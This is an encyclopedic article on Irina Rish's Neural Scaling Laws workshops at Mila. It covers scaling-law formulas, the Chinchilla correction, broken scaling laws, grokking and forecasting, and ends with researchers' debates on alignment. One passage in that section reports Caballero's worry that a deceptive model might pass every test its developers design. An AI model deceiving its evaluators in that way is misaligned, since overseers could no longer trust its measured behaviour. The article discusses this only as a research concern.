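# Irina Rish's Neural Scaling Laws workshops at Mila, 2021–2023

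## The six workshops and the scaling laws they studied

The Neural Scaling Laws workshops are a series on how neural networks change as developers give them more parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), training data and computing power. Irina Rish, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, launched the series in October 2021, and her group had held six workshops by December 2023. The speakers were academics, staff of companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and members of volunteer groups that build AI models in the open.

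Rish worked across neuroscience and AI for two decades at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center before joining the Université de Montréal in 2019, according to CERC-AAI Lab's *CERC in Autonomous AI Lab @ UdeM & Mila*. Her laboratory is named after the post she holds, the Canada Excellence Research Chair in Autonomous AI. The Canadian government granted the chair's research programme ten million dollars for 2020 to 2027, and CERC-AAI Lab's *Canada Excellence Research Chair in Autonomous AI* describes the goal as AI with "more general, human-like intelligence". Rish took up scaling fairly late. *Talks and Interviews*, the list of her lectures, includes tutorials on continual learning in July 2021 and a first talk on neural scaling laws, at IBM, on 26 August 2021. The first workshop followed two months later.

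### What the organisers were after

The announcement of *The 4th workshop on Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) has the fullest statement of purpose. The organisers wanted a forum on large pretrained models, with a focus on measured scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to data that describe how a model's error or score changes with its size, training data or computing power. They also wanted to explore the trade-off between what such models can do and how safe they are. CERC-AAI Lab's *The 6th workshop on Neural Scaling Laws* (2023) treated it as an open question whether there is a trade-off or "synergy" between capability and alignment (making an AI system act as people intend).

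Both statements reflect the aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI). In their 2022 announcement, the organisers defined AGI as a broad, versatile AI that adapts quickly to a wide range of situations and tasks, "both novel and those encountered before". They restated this in terms of continual learning, the study of systems that learn one task after another. A network that trains on a new task tends to overwrite what it learned from old ones, but if it resists change strongly enough to prevent this, it learns the new task badly. Researchers call the ability to learn new tasks plasticity and the ability to retain old ones stability. By the organisers' definition, an AGI balances the two well.

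The workshop definition differs from the one most people in the industry had in mind. Rish also quotes OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", in an undated set of slides titled *Scaling Laws, Emergent Behaviors, and AI Democratization*. The workshop definition doesn't compare systems with humans or mention work. It would exclude a program that outperformed every accountant but forgot accounting once it learned law.

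The definition also explains why the announcements link scaling to several older research topics. Transfer learning reuses what a model learned on one task for another, meta-learning trains a model to pick up new tasks quickly, and out-of-distribution generalisation is success on data unlike the training data. Each topic had its own methods, but GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, could handle many new tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, and OpenAI had achieved this largely by making the model bigger. In her slides, Rish expressed the resulting hope as a question, whether scaling might be "one path to solve them all". In *Complex Systems View of Large-Scale AI systems*, a short talk from December 2023, she recalled that her programme began when "we were all very excited about building AGI as soon as possible" and people talked much less about safety.

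### From retreat to conference fringe

The speakers below are a selection from the programmes. The first three workshops carried no special title, so their themes come from the sessions.

| No. | Date | Place | Theme | Speakers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 2021 | Mont-Tremblant, Quebec | Scaling laws; phase transitions | Jared Kaplan, Ethan Caballero, Guillaume Dumas |
| 2 | 2021–22 ski season | Mont-Tremblant, Quebec | Groups training large models; phase transitions | Michael Levin, Yasaman Bahri, Ethan Dyer |
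| 3 | 27–29 June 2022 | Saint-Sauveur, Quebec | Theory and engineering of large models | Greg Yang, Max Tegmark, Sandeep Subramanian |
| 4 | 2 December 2022 | New Orleans | "Towards Maximally Beneficial AGI" | Leo Gao, Thomas Wolf, Joel Hestness |
| 5 | 28 July 2023 | Hawaii, beside the ICML conference | Emergent behaviours and phase transitions | Neel Nanda, Rylan Schaeffer, Andrey Gromov |
| 6 | 15 December 2023 | New Orleans | "Scaling, Alignment & Open-Source AI" | Percy Liang, Dirk Groeneveld, Luke Zettlemoyer |

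The first workshop was more like a weekend away than a conference. The participants drove up from Montreal on the first afternoon and heard an overview from Rish and Ethan Caballero, then a master's student at Mila. Caballero was also one of the organisers, according to The Inside View's podcast interview *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*. The next day had a morning on physics and machine learning, an hour with Kaplan and an hour for discussing scaling and the future of AI. The last day ended with a hike up the mountain. The second workshop lasted five days, two of them partly for skiing, and added groups that had their own large models, including AI Sweden and the open-source collectives EleutherAI and LAION.

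The third workshop, in Saint-Sauveur, was again held at a country hotel but was open to more people. They could apply to attend in person or register to follow remotely, according to Mila's *3rd Neural Scaling Laws Workshop* (2022). The next three workshops were timed to coincide with two of the largest machine-learning conferences. The fourth and sixth took place in New Orleans during the week NeurIPS met there, and the fifth accompanied ICML in Hawaii. (Rish's slides mistakenly list the Hawaii meeting as the fourth.) The fourth workshop took place two days after OpenAI released ChatGPT and included 17 talks, a poster session and a panel in one day.

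The move gave the workshops a much larger pool of speakers but left less time for discussion. In 2021 Kaplan had an hour for his talk and another for the discussion after it; at the sixth workshop the standard slot was 15 minutes, including questions. Perhaps for that reason, the group kept holding retreats. It returned to Mont-Tremblant on 3–5 November 2023 for *AI @ Scale* (2023), a weekend on capabilities and alignment outside the numbered series, and planned another retreat there for March 2024.

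Video is the main record of what the speakers said, and it is incomplete. The first workshop has recordings of the overview, the physics session, and Kaplan's talk and discussion, but no link for the final morning. At the second, the organisers filmed nearly all the invited talks and the closing panel, but deliberately did not record the students' accounts of unfinished projects. The Saint-Sauveur programme has no video link for Naomi Saphra's talk on variance in training, David Krueger's discussion of AI safety, or two of the first evening's three student talks. Leo Gao's talk at the fourth workshop is available only as slides, and that day's panel has no link. The fifth workshop has the most complete record, with video of all ten talks but not of the three discussion periods. Most of the sixth is also on video, including its long panel on open-source AI, but the talks by Luke Zettlemoyer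 and Ce Zhang are not.

### Kaplan's law

Jared Kaplan, the invited speaker at the first workshop, is a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who had worked with OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic. He, Sam McCandlish and colleagues presented the laws in a January 2020 paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Before the workshop, in the abstract for a physics lecture at Rutgers University titled *Scaling Laws in Machine Learning and GPT-3*, Kaplan called the laws "both precise and very universal" and said he would explain how they led to GPT-3.

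What they measured was the loss, a standard score for language models on which lower is better. A model reads a text and, at each step, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over the text. Kaplan and his colleagues trained many models of different sizes and found that, as long as neither data nor training time held a model back, the loss followed

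L(N) = (Nc/N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that merely encode the vocabulary, and Nc is a constant of about 8.8 × 10^13. This is a power law: multiplying N by a fixed factor always multiplies L by a fixed factor. Make the model ten times larger and the loss changes by a factor of 10^−0.076, or about 0.84. It does not matter whether the step is from one million parameters to ten million or from one billion to ten billion. If one takes logarithms of both sides, the formula becomes a straight line with slope −0.076, which is why scaling plots have logarithmic axes.

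The law gives a loss of about 2.38 for a billion parameters and 1.99 for ten billion. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the right token therefore rises from about 9% to about 14%. Equal reductions in loss require ever larger increases in parameters, and halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many. Similar laws held for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computing power, with an exponent of 0.050.

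The slow curve was still useful because it was regular. The largest model in the 2020 study had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion, so a lab that trusted the line could estimate the larger model's loss before paying to train it. In her slides, Rish calls scaling laws "investment tools" for this reason. Her example is image recognition, where convolutional networks, the older design, beat transformers on smaller datasets but lose to them on larger ones. A researcher who compared the two only at small scale would have backed the wrong design. The formula does not predict which abilities a model will have. Loss can fall smoothly while the score on a particular task, such as arithmetic, stays near zero and then jumps. Such jumps led Caballero, Rish and two co-authors to the "broken" scaling laws of 2022, whose slope can change.

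The power laws predate Kaplan's work, as Rish has been careful to point out. Her slides start the history in 1994, when Corinna Cortes, Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues fitted a power law to a multilayer network's test error as the dataset grew. In 2017, Joel Hestness, who later spoke at the fourth workshop, and colleagues showed that such laws hold over many orders of magnitude. Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues extended them to model size in 2019. By Rish's account, Kaplan's 2020 paper extended them to computing power and, through its link with GPT-3, made the subject mainstream.

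### The Chinchilla correction

A lab with a fixed amount of computing power has to choose between a bigger model and more training data, because the computation needed for training is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of data. In their 2020 paper, Kaplan and his colleagues advised using most of any increase in computing power to train a bigger model, a conclusion that did not last. Their fits implied that ten times the computing power called for a model about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data. GPT-3 fits that pattern, with fewer than two training tokens for each parameter.

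In March 2022, five months after the first workshop, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which everyone knows as the Chinchilla paper after the model in it. They trained more than 400 models, and one of their three methods was to fit a formula with both quantities in it:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens, E is the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable, and the other two terms are the penalties for too small a model and too little data. With a fixed amount of computing power, increasing N means cutting D proportionally. The split is best when a small shift either way lowers one penalty by as much as it raises the other, which happens where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The fitted exponents α and β were close, so model size and data should grow at about the same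 rate. With ten times the computing power, the model should be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as much data.

DeepMind then tested the advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model Gopher had used about the same amount of computing, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored higher on most benchmarks. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement largely to how the 2020 team had scheduled the learning rate, the size of each training step. In 2024, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song also attributed much of the gap to the 2020 team's decision to leave vocabulary parameters, which make up a large share of a small model, out of its parameter counts.

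This left the power laws intact but changed the advice on how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. That advice has since changed again. The Chinchilla split minimises only the cost of training, but a company that serves a model to millions of users also pays each time the model runs, which gives it a reason to train a smaller model for longer. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which is more than 90 times as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla used.

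### The courses, and the workshops since

Rish taught the same material to graduate students between workshops. The first course, Université de Montréal's *Neural Scaling Laws and Foundation Models*, met twice a week from January to April 2022. One lecture reviewed the workshop series and introduced phase transitions, the abrupt changes in behaviour studied in physics, which had been the topic of a morning at the first workshop. Students then did much of the teaching. Caballero presented Kaplan's 2020 paper, and for their projects students looked for scaling laws in image captioning, reinforcement learning and resistance to adversarial attacks.

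A companion programme, Mila's *Neural Scaling Seminar Series* (2022), brought in outside speakers. Kaplan returned on 21 April 2022 to talk about training a helpful and harmless assistant. Greg Yang of Microsoft spoke on 1 June about tuning a huge network by tuning a small one, and his talk at Saint-Sauveur four weeks later had nearly the same title. The public record is incomplete here too, because Mila kept the EleutherAI and Aleph Alpha videos internal, and the announcement of a session with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said there would be no recording.

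By the next winter, the Université de Montréal course had been renamed *Towards AGI* (2023) and covered more alignment. Its lecture on the history of scaling covered both the 2020 paper and the Chinchilla paper. Guillaume Dumas gave a longer version of his tutorial on phase transitions from the second workshop. Students presented work that had been on the New Orleans programme weeks earlier, including Gao's research on reward models, which are networks that learn to predict human judgements. Rish taught successors to the course in 2024 and 2025.

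The seventh workshop, held jointly with the chip company Cerebras in Vienna on 22 July 2024, covered transfer and multilingual models (CERC-AAI Lab, *The 7th workshop on Neural Scaling Laws*, 2024). The eighth took place over two evenings in San Diego, on 5 and 6 December 2025. Its main subject was inference, which means running finished models for users, and its limits of memory, speed and cost (CERC-AAI Lab, *The 8th workshop on Neural Scaling Laws*, 2025).

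## Predicting large models from small ones

A forecast from small models is useful only if the pattern in them continues at sizes nobody has trained yet, and researchers disagreed about why the pattern exists. The organisers of the fifth workshop, in July 2023, asked whether researchers can only fit curves to scaling laws and sudden changes in ability, or whether these follow from deeper principles such as those of statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with very many parts. They cited Ethan Caballero's work on curves that bend as an example of the first view, and theories by Yasaman Bahri, Jared Kaplan and others as examples of the second. Kaplan, Bahri and Caballero had shared a panel at the second workshop.

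### Curves that bend

Kaplan's straight line fits neither the sudden jumps on some tasks nor "double descent", in which the error falls, rises and falls again as the model grows. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed one formula for all these cases, adapted from a form that astrophysicists use:

y = a + b·x^(−c0) · ∏ (1 + (x/di)^(1/fi))^(−ci·fi)

The product runs over the breaks, i = 1 to n. With no breaks, the formula is an ordinary power law plus a constant.

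| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| y | The measure of performance, such as an error rate | to be predicted |
| x | Whatever the developers increase: parameters, data or computing power | up to 10^8 |
| a | The limit that y approaches as x grows without end | 0 |
| b | The height of the curve | 1 |
| c0 | The slope of the first segment on logarithmic axes | 0.2 |
| di | The value of x at which break i occurs | 10^6 |
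| ci | The change in slope at break i | 0.3 |
| fi | The width of break i; a small value gives a sharp corner | close to 0 |

Each break contributes one factor to the product. When x is far below di, the term (x/di)^(1/fi) is almost zero, so the factor is almost 1 and has almost no effect. When x is far above di, that term is much larger than 1 and the factor becomes (x/di)^(−ci), which makes the line steeper by ci.

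In the example, the error falls as x^(−0.2) until x reaches a million, where it is about 0.063. Beyond this break it falls as x^(−0.5), so increasing x another hundredfold divides the error by ten, to about 0.006. A researcher who had measured only models below the break would extend the first trend to x = 10^8 and predict an error of about 0.025, four times the actual value.

Caballero and his co-authors tested the formula on a benchmark of scaling measurements that Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had released in 2022. For each task, they fitted the curve to results from smaller training sets and checked it against held-out results from larger ones. They measured the errors on a logarithmic scale and compared them with those of four earlier formulas. Their formula gave the best extrapolation on 50 of 72 image-classification tasks (69%) and 15 of 20 language tasks (75%). The next best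 formula was best on 14% of the image tasks, and no other formula was best on more than 10% of the language tasks.

The new formula often beat earlier methods, but not always by much. In the version for a machine-learning safety workshop at NeurIPS in December 2022, Caballero and colleagues reported an average error 0.86 times that of the best earlier method. On some tasks from Caltech101, a small image collection, the formula did clearly worse than a plain power law.

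### The trouble with sharp breaks

A good fit to known data would prove little here. A law with one break has six adjustable constants, and each further break adds three. Caballero and colleagues note that, with enough segments, the formula can fit any smooth curve, so the evidence for it has to come from the held-out points. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic thought the formula had too many parameters and no causal justification for them. Another objected that it gives no way to tell when the next break will come.

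Caballero replied that this depends on how sharp the break is. Researchers can predict a gradual enough break from earlier data, although they need a very large number of training runs to average out the noise, but they can't predict a sharp one. In the example above, halfway to the break, at x = 500,000, the curve is already 11% below the straight line if the break is gradual (f = 1). If the break is sharp (f = 0.1), the curve is only 0.003% below the line, a difference that ordinary variation between training runs would hide.

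Caballero and his colleagues met this limit in the paper's arithmetic experiment. They trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers, with training sets of 144 to 1,008 examples and more than 1,000 runs at each size. The curve steepened at about 415 examples, but they could extrapolate it accurately only by including results from training sets of at least 720. When they simulated the same curve without noise, they still needed points from 415 upwards. So they could predict how the ability would grow once it had begun to appear, but not when it would appear. This is a serious gap, because they hoped developers could use the method to get warning of new and possibly dangerous behaviour.

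Large language models also provide few data points for fitting a curve. OpenAI published GPT-3's scores at eight model sizes. The seven smaller models were enough to predict the largest model's score on some tasks, but on many others the scores varied too much. A fitted curve also gives a single best guess with no range around it, which *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) treats as a weakness of both the broken law and its predecessors. Researchers still use the basic idea. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) cites Caballero's work and fits training loss with two power-law terms instead of one.

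### Why there are power laws at all

Bahri and Dyer, who both spoke at the second workshop, had tried to derive the exponents that others were measuring. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), which they wrote with Kaplan and other colleagues, traced the exponents to two mechanisms.

One is random variation. As a model of fixed size trains on more data, it approaches the network it would become with unlimited data, and the remaining gap in loss comes from the randomness of a finite sample. The variance of a sample average shrinks in proportion to 1/D, where D is the number of examples, and the gap shrinks at the same rate. A similar argument holds for a very wide network as it gets wider on a fixed dataset. Bahri and her colleagues call this the variance-limited regime and predict an exponent of 1 whatever the architecture or data. They found values close to 1 both in networks of about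 1,000 parameters with far more examples than parameters and in very wide networks with about 100 examples.

Language models improve much more slowly than that, with exponents below 0.1 in Kaplan's 2020 measurements. The relevant mechanism here is the second one, the resolution-limited regime. A photograph consists of many thousands of numbers, but realistic photographs vary in far fewer independent ways, and the number of those ways is the intrinsic dimension of the data, d. With D training examples scattered over this d-dimensional space, the typical distance from a new case to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes 2^d times as much data, which is eight times as much in three dimensions and about a million times as much in twenty.

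If the right answer changes smoothly from one case to the next, a shorter distance means a smaller error, and the loss follows a power law whose exponent is proportional to 1/d. The theory also suggests that the exponent is about 4/d. A network that approximates a smooth function with flat pieces has an error proportional to the square of the distance, and the loss is roughly the square of that error, so it scales roughly as the fourth power of the distance. The same argument applies when the model's size is the bottleneck, with parameters in place of examples.

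To test this, Bahri and her colleagues had one network generate the data and another learn from it, which let them set the dimension. The measured exponents closely matched 4/d. The match was less clear on standard image collections. Two other results fit the idea that the shape of the inputs determines the exponent. Merging the 100 categories of one image collection into fewer, broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images in another changed it strongly.

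*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) refined the distinction by treating the two mechanisms as present together. Whichever of data or model size is the bottleneck has the resolution-limited exponent, and the other has the variance-limited one. But the theory is still hard to use for forecasting. In the abstract for a 2023 physics talk, *Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, Bahri wrote that a full prescriptive framework was lacking, and according to *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025), it is still unclear how such theories carry over to large language models. These theories also assume smoothness, so they offer a reason for straight lines but little help with an ability that appears abruptly.

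The theory of very wide networks yielded one practical tool, Greg Yang's µTransfer. Before training, developers must choose settings such as the learning rate, and the best values normally shift as a network gets wider. Yang's method rescales the initial weights and the learning rates with width so that the best values stay the same. A team can then tune a small network and copy its settings to a large one. In abstracts for their 2022 talks at Mila, Yang and Edward Hu reported that they had tuned a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters using 7% of the computing power needed to pretrain it. They said it performed about as well as an original GPT-3 model twice its size, "with some asterisks". µTransfer predicts which settings will work well at large scale, but not how good the resulting model will be.

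### Grokking, a sudden change in miniature

Sudden changes are expensive to study in large models, so several speakers turned to grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones. On the second day of the Saint-Sauveur workshop, Eric Michaud of MIT gave a talk with the same title as a paper he had co-written, *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022). The paper looked for the cause of grokking in the way a network represents numbers.

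Their simplest network learned to add two numbers from 0 to 9, which makes 55 different sums. It gave each number a position in space, added the two positions and computed the answer from the result. Suppose it has learned that 6 + 8 is 14. If the positions of 5 and 9 add up to the same point as those of 6 and 8, the network will also get 5 + 9 right without having seen it. Whenever two sums in the training set have the same answer, training pushes their pairs of positions towards adding up to the same point. With enough of these constraints, all ten numbers have to lie at equal intervals along a line, and the network gets every sum right.

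This let the researchers calculate how likely a random training set was to contain enough constraints. The probability rose sharply when the set included about 40% of the sums, or 22 of the 55. When they trained networks, the time needed to reach an orderly arrangement also changed abruptly at about 40%. Above that threshold, more data made learning faster, as the theory implied, although the theory matched the number of steps only roughly. Curve fitting can't supply this kind of explanation, because the threshold comes from the structure of the task. But the explanation depends on knowing that structure completely, which is possible for addition but not for most of what a language model learns.

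The delay turned out to be avoidable. Liu and colleagues trained networks under many settings and sorted the results into four phases. In comprehension, a network passed 90% accuracy on new examples less than 1,000 steps after it had done so on the training examples. In grokking, the gap was longer. In memorisation, the network passed 90% only on the training examples within 100,000 steps, and in confusion it passed 90% on neither set. Grokking lay between comprehension and memorisation, and the researchers suspected that it was a sign of poorly chosen settings. When they trained a transformer on addition modulo 53 (where sums wrap around after 52, like hours on a clock) and randomly switched off a large share of its units during training, it solved new examples in under 1,000 steps, without the delay.

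Rish's group asked whether grokking could be predicted. In *Scaling Laws and Emergent Behaviors in Foundation Models*, Rish distinguishes "closed-box" prediction, which uses only a system's past behaviour, from "open-box" prediction, which also uses its learning dynamics and internal measurements. The broken scaling law is a closed-box method. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, including Rish and Guillaume Dumas, tried the open-box approach on addition modulo 97 in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023). In one run, the network had fitted its training examples within 300 steps but needed nearly 7,000 to master new ones. Across many settings, the strength of the oscillations in the training loss over the first 400 steps followed a pattern similar to that of the final accuracy on new examples. The result was promising, but it rested largely on a visual comparison of two charts and had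 not been tested as a forecasting method.

Researchers have since found a more precise signal in the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of a network's weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had already shown in *Omnigrok* that holding the norm fixed during training almost eliminates grokking. Experiments in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) showed that grokking occurs when the norm falls to a critical value. In one setting, this value stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of examples used for training rose from 30% to 65%, but it depended on the size of the task and on weight decay, which shrinks weights during training. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 14 runs with a clear delay and found that networks whose norm shrank faster grokked sooner. The norm and the speed of its decline both give advance signs of grokking,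 but the critical value has to be measured separately for each kind of network and task.

Much of this work borrows the term "phase transition" from physics but uses it more loosely. In physics, strictly speaking, only an infinitely large system has a perfectly sharp transition. Liu and colleagues' phases depend on cut-offs they chose, such as 90% accuracy and 1,000 steps, while Caballero and his co-authors apply the term to any curve with a break, however gentle. Dumas called his session at the first workshop "Critical views about critical phenomena". The reading listed in Mila's *Scaling Laws & Emergent Behaviors* for his longer 2023 tutorial included the paper "How critical is brain criticality?"

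### How well forecasts work on actual tasks

Rylan Schaeffer, a speaker at the fifth workshop, and colleagues argued in 2023 that some sudden jumps come from how researchers score a task. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 90%, its score rises from 0.1% to 35%, with most of the gain at the end. A score that gives credit for each digit would show steady progress.

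Some tasks remain unpredictable even with a better choice of score. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study to see whether a model's loss predicted its score. Only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement. On the others, scores changed direction, jumped suddenly, followed no clear trend, or fell as the loss improved.

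The predictions were also sensitive to seemingly minor choices. When the researchers used a question-answering test to compare models trained on two collections of text, the collection that looked better changed depending on whether they measured loss on web text or on computer code. Another test gave an irregular curve in one team's experiments and a smooth one in another's. The 39% is therefore specific to one set of experiments, and some of the irregularity may come from the measurements. In one case, a trend was hidden only because the models' losses were too similar.

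Forecasts are more accurate when less changes between the small models and the large one. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that loss corresponds to ability across model sizes and architectures as long as the pretraining data stay the same. Under controlled conditions, accuracy itself often follows a simple power law in compute, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). But developers also train models further after pretraining, for example to follow instructions, and this can shift scores considerably with no change in pretraining compute. A laboratory that scales up a fixed recipe therefore has much better grounds for a forecast than one that compares different recipes. It still needs a family of smaller models, which, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026)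 notes, a team evaluating a single new training run doesn't have.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) takes the fitting side in the old disagreement between fitting and explaining. It uses a neural network instead of a formula to continue accuracy curves, and trains the network on published checkpoints of other models. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99%, against 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. This takes curve fitting about as far as it can go, since the method doesn't assume any particular shape.

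The other method addresses the lack of any signal before an ability appears, which Caballero's formula could not handle. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gave small models part of the solution to each problem, so that they scored above zero. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, unaided models scored near zero until training had used about 10^22 arithmetic operations. Models trained with a thousandth of that computation scored above 7% when shown a solution with half of its words hidden.

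The researchers found that more help raised accuracy much as a larger model did, so they could fit one curve to both and use it to predict how a large model would do without help. In their main test, they used only models trained with up to 10^20 operations to forecast one trained with 10^23, which scored 25.9%. The forecast using hints was within 3 percentage points, while a standard law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Adding unaided results from models trained with up to 10^22 operations reduced the standard law's error only to 12 points. Across several families of models and three sets of problems, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The method requires either a correct solution to each problem or a stronger model to supply the hints, so for an ability that no model yet has, someone must first be able to write the solutions.

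## The talks on alignment

The workshops were slow to address alignment, the question of whether a large model will do what people want, which forecasts of its abilities don't answer. No session in the October 2021 programme has alignment in its title. The Université de Montréal course page for Rish's first scaling course, held the next winter, lists a "brief (impromptu)" discussion of the topic after a lecture on models that combine images and text. The reading included the paperclip problem, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into them.

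David Krueger, who had taken his doctorate at Mila and ran an alignment group at the University of Cambridge, spoke on alignment for an hour at the second workshop and for half an hour at both the third and the fourth. The fourth workshop was titled "Towards Maximally Beneficial AGI", and its organisers promised in *The 4th workshop on Neural Scaling Laws* to look at measures "beyond the predictive performance". However, only three of its 17 talks had alignment or reward models in their titles. These talks, by Krueger, Leo Gao of OpenAI and the podcast host Michaël Trazzi, lasted an hour in total.

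### Krueger's case for coordination

Five weeks after the New Orleans workshop, Trazzi published *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, an interview in which Krueger said he did not think anyone could solve alignment. Researchers could keep improving it, he said, but he didn't expect them to meet the very high standard required for a system to pose no threat to human survival. He therefore thought people would need to agree not to develop or deploy some systems, which would require wide support inside and outside academia. He thought most of the risk came from development and deployment, where a company has to trade safety against performance however much research it can draw on.

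Krueger gave his reasons more fully a year later in *Sociotechnical AI safety* (Krueger, 2023). He argued that safety requires large sacrifices, and that one of the largest is the time it takes to keep people involved in decisions. An organisation may take weeks to discuss a result and decide what to do next, while an AI system could do so in milliseconds. Opponents of a pause in AI development often warn of a "hardware overhang", in which chips would pile up during the pause and progress would jump when it ended. Krueger expected a far bigger jump whenever developers stopped waiting for human decisions.

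In the same talk he described a "ditch of danger", in which partial progress on alignment can make AI more dangerous, at least for a time. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful well before it becomes trustworthy, and the pressure to deploy it is then very strong. His example was a product that would earn its maker a billion dollars but had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 8,000 lives, nearly all outside the company.

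Krueger also had a technical reason to doubt that scale would help. In *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling*, an essay from the same month as the Saint-Sauveur workshop, he and Robert Kirk considered models that learn from a fixed dataset. Suppose the data show that people in shorts often buy ice cream, but not whether the sun is out. A model can learn to predict ice cream purchases from shorts, but giving people shorts would not make them buy more. Data from more places don't solve this, because the strength of the link depends on each place's climate. Kirk and Krueger thought such confusion was more likely to stop models from reasoning with human concepts than from becoming highly competent.

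Commenters replied that people often write about causes, so a model that predicts their writing well has to learn about causes too. One of the two writers granted this was plausible for a model's behaviour but was more sceptical about its internal reasoning. Laboratories have since added much more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions. Kirk and Krueger had left open whether such training would be enough.

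Krueger later spent six months helping to set up the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute and left in early 2024. Mattila reported in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger thinks human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course.

### Caballero's fastest path

Krueger co-supervised Ethan Caballero's doctoral research and co-wrote the broken scaling law paper with him. Caballero also expected competition to drive AI development, but he drew a very different conclusion from it. In slides for a 2023 conference presentation of that paper, Caballero and colleagues set out the argument roughly as follows:

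1. Several paths could lead to AGI.
2. Economic and military competition selects the fastest one, so that is the one the world will get.
3. Anyone who wants to steer AGI towards good ends must therefore identify the fastest path as early as possible.
4. The methods that work best in small experiments often fall behind in large ones, so identifying the path takes a way to extrapolate, which is what scaling laws offer.

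The second step rules out the coordination that Krueger wanted. It's also less certain that everyone involved wants to race. In another of Trazzi's interviews, *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI, AI Expert Surveys*, Grace described a survey in which many researchers working on AI capabilities saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and she said it was "very unclear what different people want here". This weakens the step but doesn't refute it, since a laboratory worried about the outcome may still race if it expects its rivals to.

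Knowing the path early helps only those who can influence it. In a 2022 interview with The Inside View, Caballero proposed that alignment researchers join whichever organisation had the best way of paying for supercomputers and try to reduce the "alignment tax" there. This is the extra cost or lost performance that a developer accepts in exchange for an aligned system. The plan depends on the organisation listening to the researchers. Krueger said he hated the term "alignment tax" because it suggests that a developer can pay the tax and be done.

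On the fourth step, a scaling law can rank methods that researchers have already tried but can't identify untried ones. In 2022 most forecasts concerned pretraining. The industry then found large gains in letting a model compute for longer before it answers, a shift that Rish traced in a 2025 talk, *Irina Rish AI Scale*, with OpenAI's o1 as her example. Extending every pretraining curve correctly would not have predicted those gains.

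The argument also has a gap in the middle. Caballero starts with the fastest path to AGI, but in his slides he moves to the fastest path to *maximally beneficial* AGI, which he defines as the one that scales best on all tests of capability and alignment at about the same time. Competition selects for this only if aligned systems also win in the market. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (July 2026), the researcher David Dalrymple (known as Davidad) argued that they now do, because misaligned products don't sell. Krueger's ditch is the obvious difficulty, because a product can be good enough to sell without being safe.

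In the 2022 interview, Caballero also defined alignment in terms of scaling. He said that all alignment problems are "inverse scaling" problems, meaning that they involve qualities that don't improve steadily with more computing power, data and parameters. A model might become easier to interpret and control for a long time, then harder once it far exceeded human understanding. He admitted that this definition assumes the quality can be measured. A deceptive model might pass every test its developers think of, and he expected the problem of deceptive AI to be "really hard".

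Trazzi objected that such work could speed up the arrival of AGI, and that Kaplan or someone else would find the formulas anyway. Caballero answered that he wasn't sure anyone else would, since Anthropic's researchers had described some abilities as unpredictable. He added that alignment research needs the formulas too, because only a reliable extrapolation can show whether a fix that works on small models will still work at a trillion parameters.

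This is a good reason for alignment researchers to want forecasts, but it doesn't answer the objection. Any laboratory can use the same formula to decide where to invest. It may well help capabilities first, because by Caballero's own account the main bottleneck for capabilities is probably computing power, while for alignment it is probably data and measurement. Safety researchers often don't yet have a score worth extrapolating, whereas companies already have plenty of capability scores.

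### Gao's law of over-optimisation

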